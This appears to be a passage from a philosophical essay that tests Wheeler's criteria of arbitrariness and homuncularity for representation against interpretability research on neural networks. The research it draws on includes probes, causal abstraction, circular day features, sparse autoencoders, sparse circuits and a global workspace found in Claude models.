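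A similar condition concerns the output. A network trained to report whether a review is positive will naturally have inner states that carry this information. Li and colleagues call a world model emergent only if no equally simple function could recover it from the output. The Othello network's model of the board plausibly meets this condition, since many positions allow the same moves.

Li and colleagues also hold that a world model can be causal without determining the whole output. One of their examples is a network from 2017 that was trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers held the unit at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. The unit doesn't determine the next character, but it helps determine the mood of the text, which is enough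 for Li and colleagues to count it as causal. They call a world model causally complete if it determines the whole output, and they doubt that anyone will find such a model in ChatGPT.

These conditions add to Harding's. A network might carry and use information about a property merely because the input already contained that information in a convenient form. Harding could count this as representation, perhaps rightly, but finding it would tell us little about what the network had learned.

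The definition, however, does not account for error. Taken strictly, the equation requires the network's description to match the world in every case, so a world model could never be wrong. Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, which allows some mismatches. But a mismatch might come from an error in the probe rather than in the network, and Harding's corrective intervention is a way to find out which.

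### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

Causal abstraction also uses interventions, to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, with an internal state for each of the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative unless we assume something about how networks encode information.

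One of their examples is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for such sentences has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If the giver is the first, the algorithm answers with the second name; otherwise, it answers with the first. Here Kristi is the giver and was named second, so it answers "Juana".

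If we copied the variable's value from a second sentence, where the first person is the giver, the algorithm would answer "Kristi". To test the network, the researcher copies the corresponding part of its activations from the second sentence into the first and checks whether its answer also changes to "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

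The researcher first has to find the part of the activations that corresponds to the algorithm's variable. To do this, they use an alignment map, a reversible function φ (unrelated to the φ above) that rewrites each activation vector in new coordinates, some of which belong to the variable. The researcher applies φ to the activations for both sentences, replaces the variable's coordinates in the first with their values from the second, and uses φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. The simplest map leaves the vector as it is, so each coordinate is a unit. A linear map can rotate the space, so that a coordinate is a direction, such as the sum of two units' activations. A non-linear map can also bend and stretch the space.

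Sutter and colleagues prove that, if φ can be any reversible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. They make some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as sentences can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- Activations at every layer can lead to every possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.

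To see roughly why this is enough, suppose φ puts the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and a record of the whole input in the spare coordinates. Copying the variable from a second sentence may then produce a combination that never occurs normally, because the variable no longer fits the recorded sentence. Since no ordinary activations have these coordinates, one is free to define φ⁻¹ so that it sends this combination to activations from which the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer, in this case "Kristi". Doing this for every such combination produces perfect agreement with the algorithm. The map works like an enormous lookup table, and the network need not calculate anything corresponding to the variable.

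The proof doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, but the experiments do. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models they discuss, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned to complete the sentences about two people. But with a sufficiently complex map, models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy before training, when their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

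A much smaller network gave a similar result. It had to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, matched or unmatched. Even before the network was trained, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy. After training, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might have suggested where the algorithm's variables were. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared.

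A random network hasn't learned the algorithm, so the map must supply much of what the test is meant to find in the network. Overly powerful probes raise the same problem, but here even a successful intervention doesn't rule it out. An intervention alone is therefore not enough to satisfy Harding's use condition. It must also change the activations in a way that matches how the later layers use them.

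The experiments don't show that every algorithm is equally easy to match in practice. For one algorithm on the small network, even the non-linear map stayed at around 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map wasn't powerful enough. The maps for the language models also failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Requiring maps to work with new names is sensible and would have ruled these out, but nobody has shown that it would exclude every map that performs the computation itself instead of finding it in the network.

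### What a restriction on the map assumes

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to perfect agreement only towards the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. It looks as if the map finds something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes did better than the model itself, so it too may have been learning the task.

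Restricting the map limits what can count as a vehicle of representation. If the map must be linear, an inner state carries a variable only if that variable has its own directions in activation space. If the map leaves the units as they are, the variable must have its own units. Harding makes a similar assumption when she limits plausible probes to linear ones, and so do Li and colleagues when they choose which functions can be used to read a world model. Each of these tests depends on some view about what form a representation takes.

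Causal abstraction goes further by requiring each variable of the algorithm to have coordinates that no other variable shares. This is close to the first commitment of Burnston's algorithmic homuncularism, which gives each content a distinct vehicle. The interventions test something like the second commitment, by checking whether changes to these coordinates have the effects expected from the algorithm. The parts needn't be modules in Wheeler's sense, because they can be directions that run through the same units, but researchers who look for them are still looking for separable vehicles.

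Harding's test has a milder version of this requirement, in which the researcher must be able to change one property while leaving others nearly unchanged. If two properties are so closely related in the training data that no intervention can separate them, she accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

Requiring linearity could also exclude real representations. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can find the plane in which a circle lies, but it can't turn the position around the circle into a single coordinate. A researcher who allowed only straight directions might conclude that the model had no state for the day of the week. Allowing any curve, however, would let the researcher find almost any representation they looked for.

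The best reason for restricting a test in a particular way would come from the layers that use the activations. If the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, it can easily pick out a direction, so a linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for it. If later layers can use activations arranged in a circle, the test should allow circles too. Choosing a restriction therefore requires evidence about what the later layers can use, which makes the consumer of a representation about as important here as it is in Wheeler's account.

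## Whether learned codes are arbitrary

To choose a fair probe, a researcher has to know what a network's later layers can use. That knowledge is also relevant to Wheeler's arbitrariness condition, which says that whether something could substitute for a state must depend on the information it can carry. Engineers choose the code for a digital heating controller, but training produces the codes in a neural network, and it isn't obvious which other codes would have worked.

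Learned codes are trivially arbitrary with respect to hardware, because a network's output doesn't depend on what physically stores its numbers. The same is true of a spreadsheet or a network with random weights, so a more useful question is whether different numbers could have done the same job.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose a small network calculates the price of museum tickets, which cost £2 for an adult and £1 for a child. One of its layers has two linear units, which pass on their summed inputs unchanged. The first unit's activation is the number of adults, a, and the second's is the number of children, c. The next layer multiplies these by its weights, 2 and 1, and adds the results.

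Now rotate the layer's activations by about 53 degrees:

new first unit = 0.6a − 0.8c

new second unit = 0.8a + 0.6c

The same rotation turns the next layer's weights from 2 and 1 into 0.4 and 2.2. The prices don't change:

| Group | Original activations | Original price | Rotated activations | Rotated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adults, 1 child | 3, 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 | 1, 3 | 0.4 × 1 + 2.2 × 3 = 7 |
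| 1 adult, 3 children | 1, 3 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 | −1.8, 2.6 | 0.4 × (−1.8) + 2.2 × 2.6 = 5 |

The pattern (1, 3) stands for one adult and three children in the original network, and for three adults and one child in the rotated one. Neither rotated unit counts adults or children by itself, but each count is still a weighted sum of the two units.

This works for any rotation R, any activations h and any next-layer weights W, because the two changes cancel:

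(W R⁻¹)(R h) = W h

Other reversible linear changes, such as stretching the space in one direction, cancel in the same way.

Most units apply a further rule to their totals. A common one, called ReLU, turns negative totals into zero. It wouldn't affect the original network, since the number of children can't be negative, but it would turn the −1.8 in the table into 0 and raise the price from £5 to £5.72. A layer of ReLU units allows only two kinds of linear change that the next layer can undo. One can reorder the units, or multiply a unit's activation by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. A transformer's residual stream, which one can rotate, therefore allows many more such changes than the units of its MLP layers.

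ReLU excludes the rotated code by destroying information, rather than by imposing a physical restriction of the kind that counts against arbitrariness, such as the requirement that a doorstop be heavy. Eight children alone and a group of three adults and four children would produce the same activations, 0 and 4.8. Since the first group owes £8 and the second £10, no later layer could get both prices right.

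### What the freedom to rotate doesn't show

The algebra of rotation would be the same if the weights were random and the network's output meant nothing. So rotation alone can't show that a code is arbitrary in Wheeler's sense, which concerns the different elements that could perform a function. Before we can ask why the substitutes succeed, the layer must have a function and later layers must use the information it carries.

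In the ticket network, substitute codes succeed because they preserve the information needed for the price. If we replaced both activations with the total number of visitors, the two groups in the table would each produce a 4, and no change to the later weights could give £7 for one and £5 for the other. But a single activation equal to 2a + c would work. So the network doesn't need separate counts of adults and children to set the price, though it would need them if it also had to order the right number of children's badges. Which substitutes are possible depends on the layer's job, and finding them can show that we have credited the layer with more content than that job requires.

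It remains unclear how much of the network we may change when we substitute one code for another. If we keep the next layer's weights at 2 and 1, the activations 1 and 3 give the wrong price for three adults and a child, and only pairs that satisfy one particular equation give the right one. Wheeler requires only that the elements be able to carry the information when the system exploits them suitably, so the next layer may change along with the code. But if we can adjust everything else to suit the substitute, it becomes easier for anything to count as arbitrary.

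### Whether representation needs arbitrariness

One objection to Wheeler's condition is that arbitrariness is neither sufficient nor necessary for representation. A door key shows why it might not be sufficient. Almost any pattern of teeth would open the door if we changed the lock to match, but we don't usually think a key represents anything.

Wheeler has a good answer to this half of the objection, because he never claims that arbitrariness is sufficient. He also requires the vehicle to vary systematically with what it helps bring about, and to carry information from a producer to a consumer. A key doesn't vary in this way, since its teeth stay the same every time someone opens the door. He could add that a mechanical key isn't really arbitrary, since every possible substitute has to be stiff enough to push the parts of the lock. A rotated layer avoids both problems. Its activations change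 with each group of visitors, and its substitutes share nothing except their ability to give the next layer the information it needs.

To show that arbitrariness isn't necessary, one needs a representation that works because of its shape. In an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Cummins, a toy car has to follow a winding track. As the car moves forward, a pin runs along a groove in a card and turns the front wheels. The groove has the same bends as the track, so the car stays on the track. With a card made for a different track, the car would crash. The groove seems very much like a map, but no groove with a different shape could replace it.

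Wheeler doesn't discuss this car, but he could reply as he does about the word "meow", by asking what all the possible substitutes have in common. Any substitute for the groove would have to push the pin to the correct side at the correct moment. That is a mechanical requirement, so by his conditions the groove steers the car without representing the track, much as a bending metal strip controls a heater. If instead a scanner read the card and sent instructions to a motor, a printed drawing or a list of turns could replace the groove as long as the scanner were changed to suit, and the card would qualify as a representation.

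This reply is consistent, but it commits Wheeler to saying that only one of the two cars contains a representation, even though in both cars the match between the card and the track explains why the car gets round. Someone who thinks the whole point of representation is to explain success in this way will reject his condition rather than accept that result.

### Maps and models

On one theory, inner states represent the world by sharing a structure with it. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, set out four conditions for a structural representation. The relations among its parts must correspond to relations in the system's surroundings, and this correspondence must guide what the system does. The system must also be able to use the representation offline, as a rat does when it plans a route in advance, and to detect when it is mistaken.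 The correspondence needs to be only as close as the task demands. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, who defended a similar account in 2017, stress that the degree of resemblance causally affects the system's success.

By these standards, the toy car doesn't have a structural representation either, because it can't detect that it has the wrong card. But Lee and Calder offer their conditions as sufficient for representation, not necessary, so they leave room for other kinds, including arbitrary ones. They also quote a claim that neuroscience is moving away from "thinking of cognitive representations as arbitrary symbols" and towards icons that share the structure of their targets. This makes it sound as if we have to choose between the two.

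A structural representation can also carry information. Mann (2025), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, argues that the relations between the parts of a map carry measurable information about the relations between the places it shows. Suppose a map is always accurate, and two villages are equally likely to be the closer one to a river. The map's arrangement of the villages then carries one bit of information about which is closer.

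Mann argues that if simple signals and maps both carry information, then carrying information can't explain what is special about maps. He considers whether their advantage is that they are easier to process, but concludes that computational complexity theory doesn't yet support this.

The calendar shows what the advantage might be. Seven unrelated patterns and seven evenly spaced points around a circle can both identify the day of the week, and each code carries about 2.8 bits if all the days are equally likely. With unrelated patterns, a system that adds between one and seven days to a given day could store all 49 answers. With a circle, it could use the single rule of turning a seventh of the way around for each day added. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Saturday is at about 257 degrees, and adding two days means turning about another 103 degrees, which leads back to Monday.

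The individual patterns in such a circle can still be arbitrary, even though the relations between them mirror the calendar. If we rotated the circle into a different plane of activation space and changed the later layers to match, the days would keep their order and their distances from one another. We could even replace the circle with unrelated patterns and give the later layers a table of answers, but those layers would then have to do a different calculation.

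There is a real conflict only if the physical relations between the vehicles must resemble relations in the world. Lee and Calder quote a definition along these lines from O'Brien and Opie, and it fits the groove well. It fits a neural network less well, because two patterns that are close in activation space needn't be close on the chip. The distance between them is calculated from the activations. It can affect the network's behaviour only if later layers respond to it, and then Wheeler can say that it matters because of the information it carries. It is still unsettled whether trained networks use such relations or only use each pattern as a label.

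### Days in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of this kind in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and grouped the features that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

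The researchers wanted to exclude circles that were just two simpler features side by side. They defined a two-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature if they varied independently. Real activations rarely meet the definition exactly, so the researchers had to measure how nearly a feature met it.

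They then asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 questions about days and 144 about months:

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did very badly although it had the circles, so having the right structure clearly isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

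To test whether the models used the circle, Engels and colleagues moved a day's activations to another day's place on it and replaced the rest of the layer's activations with their average over all the questions. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those for the other day. The researchers concluded that the circles were the basic units of computation in these tasks.

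The experiment is good evidence that later layers get the day from this part of activation space, but it doesn't show that they use the circular order. Moving the activations from Monday's place to Thursday's would change the answer even if those layers used the seven places only as labels and looked up Thursday in a table. To show that they use the order, one has to examine the calculation.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models that Engels and colleagues tested. The model's months also lie in a circle, but it finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by turning halfway round the circle. For the addition, it uses general-purpose features whose values repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12 as the months do.

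This makes it harder to read the circle of months as a structural representation, since Lee and Calder require the system to exploit the correspondence. A different arrangement of the months might have worked just as well, if the model could still get the number 8 from its pattern for August. But structure still matters in the addition. A feature that repeats every ten numbers treats 4 and 14 alike, which mirrors a real relation between them. The model may therefore have a structural representation of numbers that helps it answer questions about months, though this doesn't establish whether Mistral does the same.

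### Between one day and the next

A circle also has points between the days. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activations for Monday slightly towards Sunday, while "very late on Monday" moved them towards Tuesday. They took this to suggest that the model represents time as continuous. If so, the shape of the circle would carry more information than seven labels could.

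Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support for it. When they moved the activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Different times of day shifted the activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size.

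They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured which hour it predicted. Moving the activations for Wednesday halfway towards the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle that distinguished early from late moved the prediction by one to two hours. So the model's information about the time of day lay outside the circle.

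Uncertainty about the day also left the gaps between days on the circle unfilled. Given "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly moved from one of the two days straight towards the centre, rather than settling halfway between the two. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday mainly shifted the whole arrangement without rotating it.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has something closer to seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They think the circle is real, and they note that correlations in the training data can produce such arrangements. Their evidence from the jumps in the output is weaker than the rest, because the effect partly reflects the model's tendency to predict the names of days, and researchers don't yet fully understand what causes the stable regions between the jumps. Days are also discrete, so a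 continuous quantity such as colour would be a fairer test of whether networks can use the space between known points.

### Networks that training made separately

In 2024, Huh and several co-authors proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, networks represent different kinds of data, such as images and text, more similarly as they get larger, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If learned codes are arbitrary, one might instead expect two networks with different random starting weights to end up with unrelated codes.

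Researchers can test whether learned codes are arbitrary by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing the relations among the resulting activations. In both networks, for instance, the nearest neighbour of "wolf" might be "dog". They can't test it by comparing the first unit of one network with the first unit of the other. Rotating a network's activations leaves every distance between them the same, so two networks could agree completely on these relations even if none of their individual units corresponded.

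Researchers disagree more about what the networks share than about whether they share anything. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. It adds that measured similarity depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the networks.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks are more alike in relational structure than in exact geometry. For example, two networks might both place "wolf" closer to "dog" than to "car" but differ in how much closer. Earlier studies had compared relations among near neighbours with measures of overall geometry, so it was hard to know whether scale or the kind of relation explained the difference. The 2026 paper separates these two factors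 and finds the same pattern when it replaces straight-line distances with distances estimated from how the data spread out locally.

Other results suggest that the shared geometry is quite detailed. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes recent work that translates one model's vectors into another's using only the geometry of each set, without matched examples. This would be hard if the networks shared only a few rough similarities. But a translation can succeed without every distance being the same, so this doesn't rule out the view that relations converge more than exact geometry does.

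The codes could still be arbitrary. Wheeler counts the genetic code as arbitrary even though nearly all living things share it. Organisms inherited that code from common ancestors, whereas networks that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor. But such networks often learn from similar data, which could lead them to similar arrangements even if others would have worked.

The convergence would count against Wheeler only if it resulted from some limit on the vehicles unrelated to the information they carry. A more direct test would be to force networks to use a different arrangement and see whether they could still learn the same task.

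## Whether trained networks divide into parts with separate jobs

A network could use arbitrary codes and still fail Wheeler's other condition, homuncularity, which requires modules that perform separate subtasks and communicate with each other. Engineers design only the general layout of a neural network, so training must have produced any part that detects quotation marks or adds numbers.

### Units, directions and circuits

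Researchers use several notions of a part. A group of units is a part in the same sense as a region of the brain, since one can point to it and remove it. A feature's direction in activation space usually runs through many units, and those units carry other features too. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as the smallest piece of the network that performs a given task. If V is the set of units and E the set of weighted connections between them, a circuit C contains some of each:

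C = (V_C, E_C), where V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E

Circuits come closest to Wheeler's modules because they are defined in terms of a task. But the researcher chooses the task, and two circuits can share most of their units. A group of units is easy to find again but may have no job of its own. A direction is more like a message than a module, as with the monkeys' neurons.

### Clusters and masks

Some early tests looked for groups of units. In 2021, Daniel Filan and several co-authors treated networks as graphs, with the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection. An algorithm sorted the units into 12 groups, aiming for strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The researchers scored the result with the normalised cut:

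n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of connections leaving the group ÷ total connection strength of its units)

Twelve groups with no connections between them would score 0. Twelve equal groups chosen at random from an evenly connected network would score about 11, because eleven-twelfths of each group's connections would be to other groups.

A few very large weights could lower the score by chance, so the researchers also scored networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. Trained networks were often easier to divide than the shuffled ones. In earlier work on small image classifiers, the group had found a much stronger effect when training included dropout, which switches off random units at each step.

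Strong connections within a group don't show that the group has a job. Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber, also in 2021, started with a subtask and looked for the weights that perform it. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask to set as many weights as possible to zero while preserving the network's performance on that subtask.

One of their networks had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The masks for adding and multiplying kept partly different weights, which suggests some specialisation. Another network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. The masks for the two pairs shared few weights, so the network had apparently learned addition separately for each pair, whereas a programmer would write one routine and use it twice.

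This lack of reuse doesn't refute homuncularity, since two separate adders would each have a well-defined subtask. But it makes the modules less useful for explanation, because understanding one adder wouldn't tell us how the other works. Masks, like powerful probes, can also create an ability that the full network never had. In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and several co-authors got good image classifiers out of large untrained networks just by choosing which random weights to keep. A fair test therefore has to compare trained networks with untrained ones.

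### More features than units

Many individual units respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor modules. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

Suppose a layer has only two units but has to record whether a text contains French, computer code or poetry. It could give the three features evenly spaced directions, 120 degrees apart:

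- French: (1, 0)
- Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Poetry: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions for whichever features are present. A later unit can score each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding the results:

| Features present | Activations | French score | Code score | Poetry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
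| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later units turn negative totals into zero, they recover a single feature perfectly. They recover two features together at half strength, and all three cancel out. The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together. In 2022, Elhage and co-authors trained toy networks that behaved this way. When features were rare enough, one network fitted five into two dimensions, and their directions formed a pentagon.

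Superposition is harder to separate than the mixed selectivity of the monkeys' neurons. A rotation can give each of two variables its own axis when two neurons carry them, but three features in two units can't each have an axis because there are only two. Removing the first unit here would disturb all three features, so the researcher has to look for directions without knowing how many there are.

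### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used to find the circles of days, try to recover these directions with their learned dictionaries. If x is an activation vector and the dictionary's entries are the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, training in a common version minimises

‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the non-negative strength of feature i. The first term measures how much the sum differs from the original activations. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the three directions above in its dictionary, the autoencoder could rewrite (0.5, 0.87) as French plus code, each at strength 1.

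The same example shows why the dictionary may not be unique. If we allow a fourth entry, it could point along (0.5, 0.87) and stand for "French and code". The autoencoder could then rebuild the activations with one feature instead of two, each at strength 1, so the penalty would fall from 2λ to λ. If texts with both features are common enough, training may therefore add the combined entry, although the network itself hasn't changed.

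In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and several co-authors tested whether real dictionaries contain a canonical set of features, meaning a complete list that can't be divided further. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of the added features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, so its list was incomplete. The researchers then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the first one's dictionary and found that many entries were combinations. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Bigger dictionaries thus captured information that smaller ones lacked, but their features weren't the smallest units of meaning.

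Wheeler could accept parts within parts, since his modules form a hierarchy. But those modules divide labour, and adding the vectors for "scientist" and "Germany" doesn't show that one part of the network recognises scientists, another recognises Germany, and a third uses their results. The survey by Barez and colleagues also lists instability across random seeds as a known problem with sparse autoencoders. If two runs on the same activations produce different features, a researcher can't assume that either run has found the network's own parts.

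A feature that isn't canonical may still pass an intervention test of whether the network uses it. Passing would support calling the feature a representation, or part of one, but would give little reason to call it a module.

### Circuits in sparse networks

A different approach is to train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit could interact with only a few others.

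For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could while leaving it able to do the task. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the small circuit that remained, one unit early in the network detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. At the end of the quoted text, an attention layer uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal from there. The model then predicts the matching mark.

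This circuit fits Wheeler's account well because its parts have simple subtasks, and one part produces information that another uses. Across the tasks, the circuits were also about 16 times smaller than those the researchers found in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The researchers imposed the sparsity, but they didn't tell the network to use one unit to detect quotation marks and another to classify them. Wheeler's conditions concern how a system works now, so a module would still count even if the training method forced it to be simple. The result is much weaker evidence about ordinary language models, which can spread a calculation over far more connections. At a given size, sparser models were also less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

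### The same picture drawn in two ways

In May 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that ordinary training may leave networks badly organised inside, even when they perform well. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. Each inner unit's activations across all the points can also be plotted as a picture, so a person can see what the unit contributes.

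Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. One network drew a skull, and Kumar and his co-authors trained another to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard training method. The two outputs looked alike, but the networks' inner pictures were very different. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open or close the skull's mouth without spoiling the rest. Comparable changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

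They called the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one thing, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should vary separately, such as the mouth and the eyes, depend on the same weights. They hypothesise that large models may have the same problem, and that this may make them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

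The skulls are good evidence that behaviour doesn't determine whether a system is homuncular, since two networks can draw the same picture while only one of them divides the work in a way we can follow. But networks that draw one picture are very different from language models. Being able to move the jaw doesn't help a network that only has to draw one skull, whereas a language model has to reuse what it has learned in countless combinations.

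Whether a network has modules seems to depend heavily on what the process that made it rewarded or allowed. The comparison also doesn't show that evolution produces modules and training doesn't. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's genetic algorithm produced designs that didn't break down into simpler subtasks. On Picbreeder, people chose the pictures and may have favoured networks whose offspring varied in interesting ways. OpenAI's result suggests that gradient descent can also produce tidy circuits under a suitable constraint.

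### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a kind of organisation in language models that nobody had imposed (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel and largely in isolation. On this theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. The researchers asked whether language models have something that works similarly, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

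They began by looking for representations that a model could put into words. Suppose we change the activations at one layer very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations for the current token and later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes these small shifts. Its value depends on the text, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts:

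J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations h at this layer)

Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activations generally dispose the model to say, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It assigns each token a direction at each layer.

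They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that can be built from a few of these directions. It resembles a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that every entry corresponds to a token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the middle layers, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

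When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

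To check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the direction for "8", the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. Similarly, as Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49.

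Most of a concept's activation pattern lies outside the J-space, so the researchers tested whether that larger part could do the same job. They estimated a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. These are the results for 90 questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
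| The J-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the concept's direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| The rest of the concept's direction | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

This is strong evidence about which part the network uses. For these questions, the later layers depended mostly on the smaller part, even though a probe might succeed by relying on the larger one.

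### One message for many readers

A workspace should make the same information available to many processes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap changed each answer to the one for China. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for numbers, perhaps because the directions for number words don't match the code the model uses to work with small numbers.

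Other processes did not use the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed one answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines. So the model can use a line's length in at least two ways, and an intervention can disrupt one without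 the other. Neurologists draw similar conclusions when an injury removes one ability and spares another.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model still classified sentiment and found answers in a given passage almost as well as before. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

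These results establish a division between kinds of processing, but not between parts of the network, because the same units carry information inside and outside the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) contrast this with their theory of the brain, which predicts special workspace neurons with long connections. They regard the difference as an implementation detail that matters little for whether a machine could be conscious. For Wheeler, the J-space is another case of messages sharing the same units, like the directions in the monkeys' neural activity.

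### Whether the workspace connects modules

Global workspace theory is homuncular, since it describes specialised processors that communicate through a common channel. Gurnee and colleagues found something like the channel, but they say they have no evidence that the processing outside it consists of encapsulated modules, which work largely independently of the rest of the system.

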